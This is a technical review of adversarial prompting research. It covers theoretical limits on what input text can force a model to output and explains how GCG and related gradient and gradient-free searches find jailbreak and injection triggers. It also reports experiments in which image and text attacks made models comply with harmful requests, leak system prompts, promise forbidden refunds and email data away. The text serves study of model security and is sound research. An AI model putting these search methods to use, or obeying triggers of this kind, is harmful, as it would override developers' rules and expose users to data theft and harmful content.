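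According to the theory, when a well-behaved text such as a system prompt comes first, the bound on the attack's length grows by an amount proportional to that text's length. With the constants measured on the Llama model, a system prompt of 100 sentences would add about 160 sentences to the bound. This is an upper limit, so shorter attacks may work. In the experiment, adding the default system prompt delayed the change by only about one sentence. The model's own replies in a conversation also count as well-behaved text, so an attacker who begins gently may have to write more in total. Generating many answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds very little to the bound, because the number of answers also enters through its logarithm.

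Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, take a similar Bayesian view but emphasise the limits of prompting. They treat a trained network as a predictor that has learned the range of tasks in its training data, and a prompt as evidence about which task is at hand. On this view, even the best possible prompt fails for some target tasks, which require changing the weights. The two papers are compatible because a prompt can make even an unlikely author likely, provided that author is already in the mixture.

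### Reachable outputs

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system, offers a more exact way to pose the question. Soatto and colleagues applied it to language models in *Taming AI Bots* (2023), but they considered only "meaningful sentences", defined from text on the internet. They held that no one can predict what a model will do when given gibberish. Their restriction excludes most of the texts that automatic search finds. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) allowed any sequence of tokens.

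They call the fixed part of the input $x_0$ and the part under the attacker's control *u*. An output *y* is reachable from $x_0$ if some *u* makes the model produce *y* under greedy decoding. The reachable set $R^k(x_0)$ contains every output that some *u* of at most *k* tokens produces. A model is *k*-ε controllable on a collection of pairs $(x_0, y)$ if

$$\Pr\{\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,\} \le \varepsilon,$$

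that is, if at most a share ε of the targets are out of reach. The text *u* can be different for every pair. A hijack that has to work in many contexts needs one *u* for all of them, which is much harder.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what *u* can do to a self-attention layer, the part of a transformer where tokens exchange information. At each position, the layer's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with weights that add up to one. They split this average into a part from the controlled tokens and a part from the fixed ones. Suppose that at position *i* the fixed tokens push the output in a direction at right angles to the desired one. The controlled tokens must cancel that push, and the size of their own contribution has a ceiling. The desired output is out of reach if

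$$\lVert Y^{\max,i}_{x,\perp} \rVert > k\,\gamma_i,$$

where the left side is the size of the unwanted push when the fixed tokens are alone, and γᵢ depends on the layer's weights, on the fixed tokens and on how large the controlled vectors can be. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in Wolf's theorem.) The right side grows with *k*, so more controlled tokens can cancel a stronger push.

The bound can prove an output unreachable but not reachable. It also covers only a single attention layer, whereas a real model stacks dozens with other operations in between. Bhargava and colleagues leave the extension to whole models open. For hijacks, the bound is mainly useful for showing how the rest of the input can limit an attack. The fixed tokens still contribute to the layer's output, and the attacker's tokens have to outweigh that contribution.

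The experiments used three whole models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, all open models from 2023. Each fixed text was a passage of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the team put the controlled tokens in front of it. They tried prompts of increasing length, from one token to ten, using GCG for those of four or more. They counted a target as reachable once they found a prompt that produced it.

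| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next in Wikitext | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model thought likeliest | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The results for evenly drawn tokens are the most informative about arbitrary behaviour. The search found prompts for fewer than half of these tokens, but where it succeeded, a token's original rank hardly affected how many prompt tokens were needed. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. A low initial probability evidently protects poorly against such prompts, which agrees with the role of α in Wolf's formula. All the percentages are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists.

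These results, however, cover only single tokens in single contexts. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so specifying the target takes 16 bits, while a ten-token prompt can carry about 160. Even with ten times as much information in the prompt as in the target, the search failed more than half the time when targets were drawn uniformly at random. A hijack that fixes unrelated ten-token outputs for 1,000 contexts would have to specify about 160,000 bits, 1,000 times what a ten-token prompt can carry. Multiplying the single-token success rates would not give the chance of forcing a longer output, because the same prompt would have to produce every token in turn. Bhargava and colleagues left outputs of several tokens to later work.

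An attacker occasionally needs to control only one token, for example when a model that screens CVs answers only "yes" or "no". The results are already worrying for such cases, though these three models had no training against injection.

### Surjectivity

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that the main building blocks of modern transformers are surjective, however they are trained. This means that every possible output can be produced by some input. They conclude that such models are open to jailbreaks in principle. The proof is short, and its steps show why this conclusion doesn't carry over to text.

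Each layer of a transformer adjusts the vectors that represent the tokens. Most current models use pre-layer normalisation. The layer first rescales the vector *x* to a standard size, then applies some operation *f* to the rescaled copy, and finally adds the result to the original:

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The rescaled copy has a limited size, so *f* can add only a limited amount. If *x* is a single number instead of a vector, *g*(*x*) is that number plus a limited amount. As *x* runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so does *g*(*x*), and since *g* has no jumps, it takes every value.

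For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves some point unchanged. To reach a target *y*, they need an input *x* with *x* = *y* − *f*(LN(*x*)). The size of the right-hand side is at most the size of *y* plus the bound on *f*, so it maps a big enough ball into itself and has a fixed point, which is the input they need. Stacking surjective layers gives a surjective network, so the result extends to a whole GPT-style model that maps a sequence of vectors to another of the same length.

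The property comes from the normalisation and the addition, and the operations inside the layer don't have it by themselves. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, for a substantial range of weights, neither softmax attention alone nor a two-layer feedforward network with the usual activation functions, ReLU and GeLU, can reach every output. With ReLU, the inner units never go below zero, so if all the weights leading to one output number are positive, that number can't fall below a fixed floor.

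They tested the positive result on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from 2025 New York Times articles, which GPT-2 can't have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words. They found input vectors that made the model produce each of the 45 texts exactly. Finding the vectors took about ten seconds per token.

### The gap between vectors and tokens

In that test the search could set every number in every input vector freely. Someone writing text can only choose from the tokens' vectors, a few tens of thousands of isolated points in a continuous space. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a suitable input exists somewhere in the space, but there is no reason to expect it to coincide with a token. Kolter described the same obstacle to creating text attacks by optimising vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems don't directly apply to text attacks.

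A counting argument supports the same conclusion. The GPT-2 test used one freely chosen vector per output token, and a vector of hundreds of precise numbers can hold far more information than a token. When the input must also be made of tokens, there are fewer possible inputs of a given length than outputs one token longer, so inputs of that length can't produce all of those outputs.

The test also left out generation. Jiang and Haghtalab read one output token from each position of the input in a single pass, so each position had its own vector to adjust. In normal use, a model takes in each new token before it produces the next. An appendix contains a theorem about this. Let $b_1$ be the vector the model puts out after the prompt and $b_2$ the vector it puts out once it has taken $b_1$ in. Each layer can move a vector only a limited distance, so the whole network can move it at most some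 distance *C*, and therefore

$$\lVert b_2 - b_1 \rVert \le C.$$

No prompt of any length can produce a pair of vectors further apart than *C*, whatever the model's weights. Surjectivity therefore fails at the second step, even if an attacker controls every number in the prompt.

The theorem doesn't guarantee safety, because it doesn't rule out any two-word output. It assumes that the model receives the raw vector $b_1$ as its next input, whereas real software picks a token and feeds in that token's vector. A token also doesn't need one exact output vector to win, only one that scores it above the others, and the region within *C* may contain such a vector for every token in the vocabulary. The theorem does mean that the positive result can't simply be extended to generated text.

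The positive result applies somewhat better to image attacks, because images can be encoded as vectors that match no token. But the image encoder can't produce every vector, and the model still has to generate its answer one token at a time.

### What prompts can make a model compute

Much of the theory of prompting concerns soft prompts, which are input vectors that a search can adjust freely. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced a stronger variant that also sets vectors inside the deeper layers, and ranked text prompts as the least expressive of the three. Every text is also a sequence of input vectors, so text can't do anything that soft prompts can't, but a behaviour that soft prompts can produce may be impossible with text.

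One such limit is that prompts of any kind, including soft ones, can't change the relative pattern of attention over the rest of the input, as Petrov, Torr and Bibi show in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). Suppose a position in the text gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another. If a prompt then takes half of all the attention, the two words get 30% and 15%, so the first still gets twice as much as the second. The prompt scales down the old result and adds its own contribution, which is the same split that Bhargava and colleagues used. A prompt therefore can't teach a model a task that requires a new attention pattern.

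This limit holds for models with fixed weights, including trained ones, but the arithmetic is exact only for a single layer whose inputs don't change. What the prompt adds in one layer alters the vectors that enter the next, which can change the attention pattern there. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. Prefix-tuning still performed badly, so the paper questions whether fixed attention patterns are the cause.

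The limit is probably mild for hijacks, because a capable assistant already prints links, copies messages and calls tools for its users. An attacker has to redirect existing skills and rarely needs to add a new one.

The broadest positive result is about a model that nobody trained. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that prompting is Turing-complete. They show that there is one transformer of finite size for which every function that a computer program can compute has a prompt that makes the transformer compute it, on every input of any length. This looks like what a general-purpose hijack needs, since the prompt selects the rule and the rule applies to every context.

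The proof works by building an interpreter. Qiu and colleagues define a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones and seven types of instruction, such as moving along a tape, writing a digit, or jumping to another instruction if the current digit is 1. The prompt lists the instructions for the desired function, and the researchers choose the transformer's weights by hand so that it carries them out one at a time. The transformer writes down its intermediate steps so that it can recover the state of the machine. Without such steps, transformers can't even tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

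The construction also relies on exact arithmetic and on "hardmax" attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token, or splits it equally among tied tokens. Softmax attention always gives every token some weight, and over a very long prompt those small weights add up. This probably explains much of the contrast with Yu's theorem, in which long prompts drown out the request. Yu and colleagues say only that the two results are compatible because the settings differ and Qiu's transformer is a special construction.

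The theorem shows that the transformer architecture allows a single model to run any program in its prompt, but not that training produces such a model. It agrees with the counting argument about prompt length. The prompt contains the program, so a function with a short program gets a short prompt and a table of random outputs gets a long one.

Capable chat models carry out a great many instructions, though less reliably than Qiu's transformer. But Qiu's transformer runs any program it is given, while developers train chat models to follow the user's instructions and ignore those in a web page the model reads. Turing-completeness therefore doesn't help an attacker if the model treats the attacker's text as data.

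*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a large class when given the right soft prompt. It also gives conditions under which a fixed, already trained transformer can't learn certain sets of examples from a soft prompt of limited size. These examples pair two different inputs with the same output, and the transformer can't learn them because, under those conditions, it always gives different inputs different outputs.

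### From existence to discovery

A proof that a text exists doesn't necessarily show an attacker how to find it. Brouwer's theorem, for example, guarantees that a fixed point exists without locating it. Qiu's proof does show how to construct the text, but only for a transformer with hand-picked weights.

Wolf's theorem comes closer, since its proof builds the prompt by sampling sentences from the bad component, and a further result shows that most sufficiently long samples work. But the component is hard to obtain. Wolf and colleagues substituted a fine-tuned copy of the model, which required the weights and examples of the bad trait.

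Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is still NP-complete for a single request with a single desired answer, and also under greedy decoding. For the proof, they designed transformers in which finding the prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle already known to be NP-complete.

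The proof should give defenders little reassurance, because it concerns the worst case, on networks built to be difficult, and an attacker only needs some attacks to succeed on some real models. Jiang and Haghtalab make the same point, and add that the many jailbreaks in circulation suggest that computational difficulty rarely prevents attacks in practice.

Bhargava and colleagues found working texts by automatic search, but each search targeted only one token in one context. Each GCG run took about two minutes on the smaller models. A search for a text that produces a longer output can fail even when such a text exists, as Carlini and colleagues found in tests with known solutions.

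## How automatic search finds attack texts

Most automatic searches for attack texts solve the same problem, whatever the attacker wants the model to do. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, which introduces a toolkit for running many published search methods through one interface, write the problem as

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(M(p_i \oplus t \oplus s_i),\, y_i\big).$$

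*t* is the trigger, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of triggers the attacker will consider, such as all sequences of 20 tokens in plain ASCII characters. For each example *i*, $p_i$ is the text before the trigger, $s_i$ is the text after it, and $y_i$ is the target. ⊕ joins pieces of text. In an injection, $p_i$ might contain the system prompt, the user's request and the top of a web page, and $s_i$ might contain the rest of the page and the marker that opens the model's turn.

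This is Bailey's Behaviour Matching with text in place of images. Each extra example makes every trigger more expensive to test.

### One step of GCG

GCG starts from an arbitrary trigger, such as twenty exclamation marks, and changes one token at a time. It uses a gradient to find promising changes. Because tokens don't vary smoothly, it uses a method from HotFlip and writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the model's table of token vectors gives the token's usual vector, so the model's computation is unchanged. The multiplication also works for values between zero and one, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry in the list. For a trigger of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, one backward pass gives 640,000 numbers, each estimating how good a particular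 token would be in a particular position.

For each position, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, makes each swap in a separate copy of the trigger, and runs the model on each copy to compute its true loss. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new trigger. Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps.

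GCG uses the gradient only to build the shortlist, so the gradient doesn't have to be accurate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

An older method, AutoPrompt, is nearly the same as GCG, except that it chooses one position first and tests swaps only there. This small difference had a large effect. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of steps and candidates and tried to make models output exact harmful strings, which averaged 16 tokens. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

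To find one trigger for many requests, GCG adds up the gradients and losses over all of them. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the trigger worked on all the earlier ones. Geiping and colleagues instead drew 8 to 32 random contexts at each step. They used the same contexts for every candidate in a step, since otherwise a candidate could score best just because its contexts were easier.

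### A toy example

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the model represents them by the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 7. (A real model uses a long list of numbers for each token.) The trigger has two tokens, with numbers *u* and *v*, and the loss is $(2u + v - 5)^2$. The search starts from AA, where the loss is 25 and the gradient is −20 for *u* and −10 for *v*. To predict how a swap changes the loss, the search multiplies the gradient by the change in the token's number.

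| Swap | Predicted change in loss | True change | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| D in position 1 | −140 | +56 | 81 |
| D in position 2 | −70 | −21 | 4 |
| C in position 1 | −40 | −24 | 1 |
| B in position 1 | −20 | −16 | 9 |
| C in position 2 | −20 | −16 | 9 |
| B in position 2 | −10 | −9 | 16 |

The swap with the lowest predicted loss is D in position 1, but it more than triples the actual loss. The gradient is correct at the starting point, but D is so far away that the loss passes its minimum and rises again on the way there. If GCG shortlists two tokens per position, it tests C and D in each position. Computing the exact losses shows that C in position 1 is best, so the search moves to CA.

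The best possible trigger is CB, which has a loss of 0 and is now one swap away. However, the gradient at CA still points towards large numbers, so the shortlist for position 2 contains D and C but not B. The best candidate is CC, whose loss of 1 is no better than CA's. GCG still moves to CC because it takes the best candidate without comparing it with the current trigger. At CC, the gradient points towards smaller numbers, so B is on the shortlist and the search reaches CB. In a real run, such moves can also raise the loss, so an implementation may record the best trigger so far.

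A run of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step tests 256,000 triggers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible 20-token triggers, so the run tests roughly one in 10^85. Each step tests fewer than one in a thousand of the triggers that differ from the current one by a single token. If only one trigger worked and it could be anywhere, such a sparse search would have almost no chance of finding it. The search's successes suggest that many triggers work, or that swaps which slightly lower the loss tend to lead to one that works.

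### Why the gradient is a poor guide

A swap between real token vectors can move in the wrong direction as well as by the wrong distance. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that GCG's ranking combines direction and distance, so a long move in a poor direction can rank above a short move in a good one. The TAO-Attack method separates them and gives priority to direction.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how well the gradient predicts the actual effect of a swap. They searched for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, rather than for attacks. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking of the shortlist, so a better rank made a swap little more likely to help. The best-ranked swaps still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, because a few of them helped a lot. The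 gradient also undervalued many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

The outcome also depends heavily on luck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting text, the gap between the best and worst results was typically about 20% of the strongest activation they knew of from ordinary text. A run can get stuck at a trigger that no single tested swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would help. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) addresses this by running several short searches and continuing from selected results, instead of using all the computation on one long run.

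Tokenisation causes another difficulty. The search works on a list of tokens, but the attacker plants a string of characters, which the victim's software splits into tokens again. If the search has put "un" next to "able", the software may turn them into the single token "unable", and the model then receives a trigger that the search never tested. Geiping and colleagues reduced the problem by restricting most searches to ASCII tokens. The version of GCG that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested filters out candidates whose tokens change when their text is tokenised again.

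### Continuous relaxation

In continuous relaxation, each position in the trigger can hold a mixture of tokens, such as 90% of one and 10% of another. Mixtures vary smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent works on them much as it does on pixels. But the attacker then has to replace each mixture with a single token, which can undo the progress. In the toy example, a mixture of 90% C and 10% D has the number 2.5, which gives a loss of 0 when A is in position 2. Rounding the mixture to C raises the loss to 1.

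Two early relaxation methods, GBDA and PEZ, did badly against chat models. In Zou's tests, neither produced any of the exact harmful strings. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that did much better by keeping the mixtures close to single tokens. After each gradient step, the method adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they sum to one, which sets many of them to zero. If the remaining weights are too evenly spread, it concentrates them further. It then takes the heaviest token in each position, computes the true loss of that text, and keeps the best text so far. In one example, the method narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

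On Vicuna, this method succeeded on 87% of harmful requests within 60 seconds each, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA, where success was judged by patterns in the replies. The method attacked 25 requests in parallel, so 60 seconds is each request's share of the total time. But it sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better text, and Geisler and colleagues concluded that effective texts seem much harder to find than effective mixtures.

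*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) also tries to narrow this gap, by adding loss terms that control how spread out each mixture is and measure its distance from the single token it would round to. Retokenisation is still a problem with relaxation, and *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) handles it by converting the chosen tokens to text and back.

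### Search without gradients

Gradient-free methods need only a score for each trigger they try. The simplest ones change tokens at random and keep changes that improve the score. One method, QCG, keeps the 128 best triggers found so far and tests 1,024 random single-token changes at each step. Another replaces up to four neighbouring tokens at once and starts again from a new trigger after 50 steps without improvement. The scores don't show in advance which change would help, so these methods can waste many trials.

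Beam search builds the trigger from left to right. BEAST, for example, keeps 15 partial triggers, tries 15 next tokens that the model considers plausible for each, and keeps the best 15 results. This is fast and tends to give more natural text, but it can't change an early token that turns out to be a bad choice. It also stops once the trigger reaches its full length, even if there is computation to spare.

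All these methods run a new search for each trigger. Another approach is to train a language model to write attacks. The training takes a lot of compute, but the trained model can then write many attacks.

### Fourteen methods on the same budget

Researchers usually claim that their new method beats GCG, but each paper uses different models and requests, and often a different loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods under the same conditions. Each method searched for 20-token triggers that would make a model begin its answer to a harmful request with specified words of agreement. They used four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B) and 15 requests, with three random starts for each. Each run could use up to 3×10^17 arithmetic operations, roughly as many as one original GCG run. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached, from 1 (best) to 14 (worst),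 and averaged the ranks.

| Method | Gradient | Candidates tested per step | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | yes | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | yes, combined with gradients from earlier steps | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | yes | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | no, random numbers instead | 32 | about 5 |
| HotFlip | yes | none | last |

Differences of more than 1.48 ranks are statistically significant. PAL was therefore better than GCG, but MAC's lead over GCG could be due to chance. RAL, which uses no gradient, performed about as well as GCG.

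GBDA, PEZ and the beam searches ranked lower. These results don't show that relaxation methods perform worse in general, because Geisler's method was not among the 14 compared. The beam searches used less computation than the other methods because they finished before using a tenth of the budget. They ranked higher when Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the methods at smaller budgets.

Methods that reached lower loss also tended to produce more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on a different task, planting passages in a search database so that the search would return them, and got nearly the same ranking. PAL came first and HotFlip last at every budget they tried, but the order of the other methods changed considerably at a thirtieth of the full budget.

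Search methods can probably still be improved. Ben-Tov and Sharif added MAC's use of earlier gradients to PAL and got the best mean rank of all, though not by a significant margin. Other researchers now use AI agents to design new search methods.

### How much gradients help

HotFlip picks the swap with the best gradient without testing it, while RAL picks swaps at random and tests them. HotFlip came last and RAL matched GCG, which suggests that most of the success comes from evaluating swaps exactly. RAL tests only 32 candidates per step, so it can take about 16 times as many steps as GCG for the same computation.

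Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, isolated the gradient's effect more directly. They used an existing test setting for two defences that train a model to ignore instructions in data. In each of 50 examples, they inserted an instruction to print a certain word, followed by a 20-token trigger. They compared two searches for the trigger, one drawing candidates from GCG's gradient-based shortlist and the other drawing them at random. Both started from the same random trigger and tested 512 candidates at each of 500 steps. On average, the best losses were almost the same. One search sometimes did much better on a particular example, but these differences shrank when they averaged over several starts.

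The results in *TROPT* are a little more favourable to gradients. PAL and RAL are versions of the same method, but only PAL uses the gradient, and it ranked about two places higher. PAL also tests four times as many candidates per step, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference. Evidence from Cardoso and colleagues suggests that the gradient contains some information but a lot of noise. How useful it is may well depend on the model and the loss. Pandya and colleagues tested only one payload and one target word, which is too narrow to show that gradients never help.

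Keeping a model's weights secret may still offer some protection, even though gradients matter so little, because a search without gradients needs to know the loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif call RAL a black-box method, yet in their experiments it had access to the probability of every token in the target answer. An attacker who sees only a commercial model's replies doesn't have this information and needs another way to tell whether a failed trigger was close to working. In the toolkit, RAL runs only on open language models, while QCG and random search can also attack a model through its public interface if the attacker scores the replies.

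### Low loss without the intended behaviour

A search can also fail because the attacker gave it the wrong goal. Zou and colleagues considered searching for a trigger that only made the model start its answer with "Sure", but saw that a trigger could do this by telling the model to forget the harmful request and tell a joke. They therefore chose a target opening that also repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb".

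Geiping and colleagues listed common refusals and searched for triggers that made all of them unlikely. The search succeeded, but Llama 2 kept refusing, now in mock-Shakespearean English, which none of the listed refusals used. It told one user that making bombs "doth go against the law". A better search method would not have helped, since the loss was already low.

Even Zou's standard target is a poor choice. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked Gemma-3-12B, keeping the search method fixed and changing one other part of the attack at a time. They added each resulting trigger to 100 harmful requests that the search had not used, and a separate model scored the answers. Three changes to the loss, including a term that steered the model's internal state away from refusal, made no consistent difference. But the median score rose by more than half when they replaced the standard target with the first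 20 tokens of an actual answer from a copy of Gemma that someone had altered to stop it refusing. When each search used ten requests at once, targets from the altered copy raised the median to about 2.9 times that of the standard target.

The altered copy comes close to Bailey's ideal jailbreak target, which is what the model would have written without safety training. A likely reason for the improvement is that the search no longer has to force an opening the model would rarely use, and that the opening of a real answer leads more naturally into the rest of it. Liu's injections that fix only the opening words may have a similar weakness.

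The highest scores came from placing the trigger inside an elaborate jailbreak prompt that people had written. The search contributed little to these scores. With twenty exclamation marks in place of the trigger, the prompt scored 72%, and searching added at most about six percentage points. The exclamation marks alone scored 2%.

Choosing a target for the search is much easier when the attacker wants one exact output, such as a link or a tool call, because that output can itself be the target. If the loss for the whole target is below 0.69, the target's probability is above one half. Each of its tokens then also has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding will produce the target in that context.

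## Separate searches for different behaviours

Even with the right target, a search may not find a text that produces it. Two studies ran a separate GCG search for each of several unrelated behaviours and reached very different conclusions. Bailey and colleagues found that text worked well only for jailbreaks. Geiping and colleagues made a chatbot reveal its instructions, promise a forbidden refund and write thousands of tokens without stopping, and concluded that free text input "allows almost any outcome".

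### The image attacks and the text baseline

Bailey and colleagues attacked LLaVA, an open model that connects the CLIP image encoder to the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The four target behaviours were writing a fixed 58-character sentence with the malware link, writing the email command containing the user's message, complying with harmful requests (the jailbreak), and answering as if the Eiffel Tower had been moved to Rome.

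For the malware sentence and the email command, each image search ran for up to 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The researchers kept the image version that did best on 100 instructions not used in the search, then scored it on another 1,000. The jailbreak test was smaller, with 25 harmful requests for choosing the image and 100 for the final score, and the researchers judged the answers to those 100 by hand.

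In most searches, the image also had to stay close to an ordinary picture. A limit of 8, for example, meant that no colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In other searches, only a square patch of the picture could change.

For the text baseline, they left the image input empty and used GCG to search for 32 tokens to append to every user message. They tried a range of settings and reported the best result for each behaviour.

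| Attack | Malware sentence | Email command | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, no limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Image, limit 32 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Image, limit 8 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Image, limit 4 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Image, limit 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Image, fixed patch covering 7% of the pixels | 95% | 4% | not tested |
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Text, 32 tokens | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

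Some of these differences come from the searches rather than the limits. An image that satisfies a limit of 4 also satisfies a limit of 8, so raising the limit from 4 to 8 can't make the best possible email attack worse. The measured rate still fell from 80% to 73%, which suggests that gaps of several points mean little. The jailbreak rate fell much further, from 92% to 64%, when the search could set the pixels freely. Many of those images had overfitted to the search target. They made the model print an opening such as "Sure, here is how you make a bomb" and then stop, which counted as a failure because the user had learned nothing. The text triggers overfitted less.

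The email command was the hardest of the three to force with an image because the model has to reproduce a template exactly and also copy a message that changes with every user. A small patch could force the malware sentence 95% of the time but the email command only 4% of the time. When the attack could alter more of the picture, it didn't depend on a lucky choice of template. Bailey and colleagues paired each of five random photographs with its own template, made of four random dictionary words with the user's message in the middle. The five images succeeded 90% of the time on average, and the rate varied little between them. An attacker who can use images can apparently choose almost any wording for such a leak.

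The text baseline did nearly as well as the images on jailbreaks but far worse on the other two behaviours. But the scoring rules for those two were much stricter about form, so the table doesn't show whether text prompts are bad at causing these behaviours or just bad at producing exact output.

Bailey and colleagues did not search for text prompts on the Eiffel Tower task. Images also had to be changed the most on this task to succeed. Their success rate was 0% when the limit on changes to the image was 4, 10% at 16, 40% at 32 and 70% at 64, against 85% with no limit. The better images also affected answers to other questions. For example, the model said that the Tiber runs beside the tower. The written instruction succeeded every time, so a search for text prompts would be informative mainly where an attacker can't use that instruction.

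### How many tokens an image takes up

Bailey and colleagues gave the text search 32 tokens because, they wrote, LLaVA converts an image into that many. That figure appears to be wrong, and the true number is probably 256.

CLIP cuts an image into square patches 14 pixels wide. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, describes a single linear layer that turns the resulting grid of features into vectors for the language model. It describes no step that merges patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore becomes 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, and *LLaMA-VID* (2023) gives the same figure for an uncompressed image of that size. A later version, LLaVA-1.5, turns images 336 pixels wide into 576 tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026).

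Two pieces of evidence point to the 224-pixel version. LLaVA's *Model Zoo*, the project's list of released models, labels the 336-pixel encoders, and the entry for the finished model built on Llama 2 13B has no such label. The patch sizes in *Image Hijacks* are also consistent only with the smaller image. A patch 160 pixels wide covers 51% of a 224-pixel image, the figure Bailey and colleagues report, but would cover only 23% of a 336-pixel one.

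Several other models of the time did use 32 tokens. Qi and colleagues give that number for MiniGPT-4, and *Efficient Multi-modal Large Language Models via Progressive Consistency Distillation* (2025) lists it for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Bailey and colleagues used BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP in other experiments, so they may have taken the number from one of them, although nothing confirms this.

If the true number is 256, the text baseline was an eighth of its intended length. Matching the token counts still wouldn't have made the comparison equal, since even a small image has vastly more possible versions than a text of 256 tokens. The malware sentence is about a dozen tokens long, so in principle it could fit within 32 tokens. The short length could still have hurt by making suitable texts rarer and so harder for GCG to find.

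Qi and colleagues compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4, where 32 was the right number of text tokens for the comparison. They searched for an image and for a text that would make the model likely to produce a set of 66 derogatory and hateful sentences, then paired the results with 40 harmful instructions. The text search used a method older than GCG.

| Share of harmful answers | Ordinary image | Attack image, no limit | Attack text |
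|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Malice towards humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The text beat the ordinary image in three categories and made the model less harmful in the fourth, violence and crime. So even with a correct token count, text was less effective than images. Qi and colleagues wrote that better discrete search might narrow the gap. For jailbreaks, it probably did. On LLaVA, GCG reached 82%, close to the best image's 92%, but the model and the requests were different, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable.

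### A wider range of targets

Geiping and colleagues investigated how many kinds of behaviour a text search could produce. They mostly attacked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with a long safety prompt that Meta had recently withdrawn because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. They ran GCG for 500 to 3,000 steps with 512 candidates per step. Triggers were 8 to 256 tokens long, and longer for a few special attacks. Unless otherwise stated, the success rates below are the average share of the target text that appeared in 50 sampled replies.

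| Behaviour | Result on the 7B model |
|---|---|
| Print a chosen series of digits | 100% |
| Give a link of the attacker's choice when asked for a translation | 100% |
| Promise a refund that the system prompt forbids | 100% |
| Repeat a system prompt that the search never used | 90.4% |
| The same, inside a command that emails it away | 54.7% |
| State false facts about the United States | 83.2% |
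| Write without stopping | average reply grew from 128 to 6,019 tokens |

In the search for triggers that reveal system prompts, Geiping and colleagues added an instruction to each prompt never to reveal it. The search drew random prompts from a public collection, 16 at a time, and used the prompts themselves as the targets, so the trigger could not just encode one fixed text. The result of 90.4% on new prompts is strong evidence that a short piece of text can encode a rule and not just an answer. That figure comes from their best run, and other triggers for the same model scored between 63% and 82% in tests with a different collection of system prompts.

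In the refund attack, the car dealership's chatbot agreed to a refund and asked for the customer's bank details. This is a better test of a hijack than the digits test because the developer had explicitly forbidden the behaviour. The system prompt attacks are a better test for the same reason.

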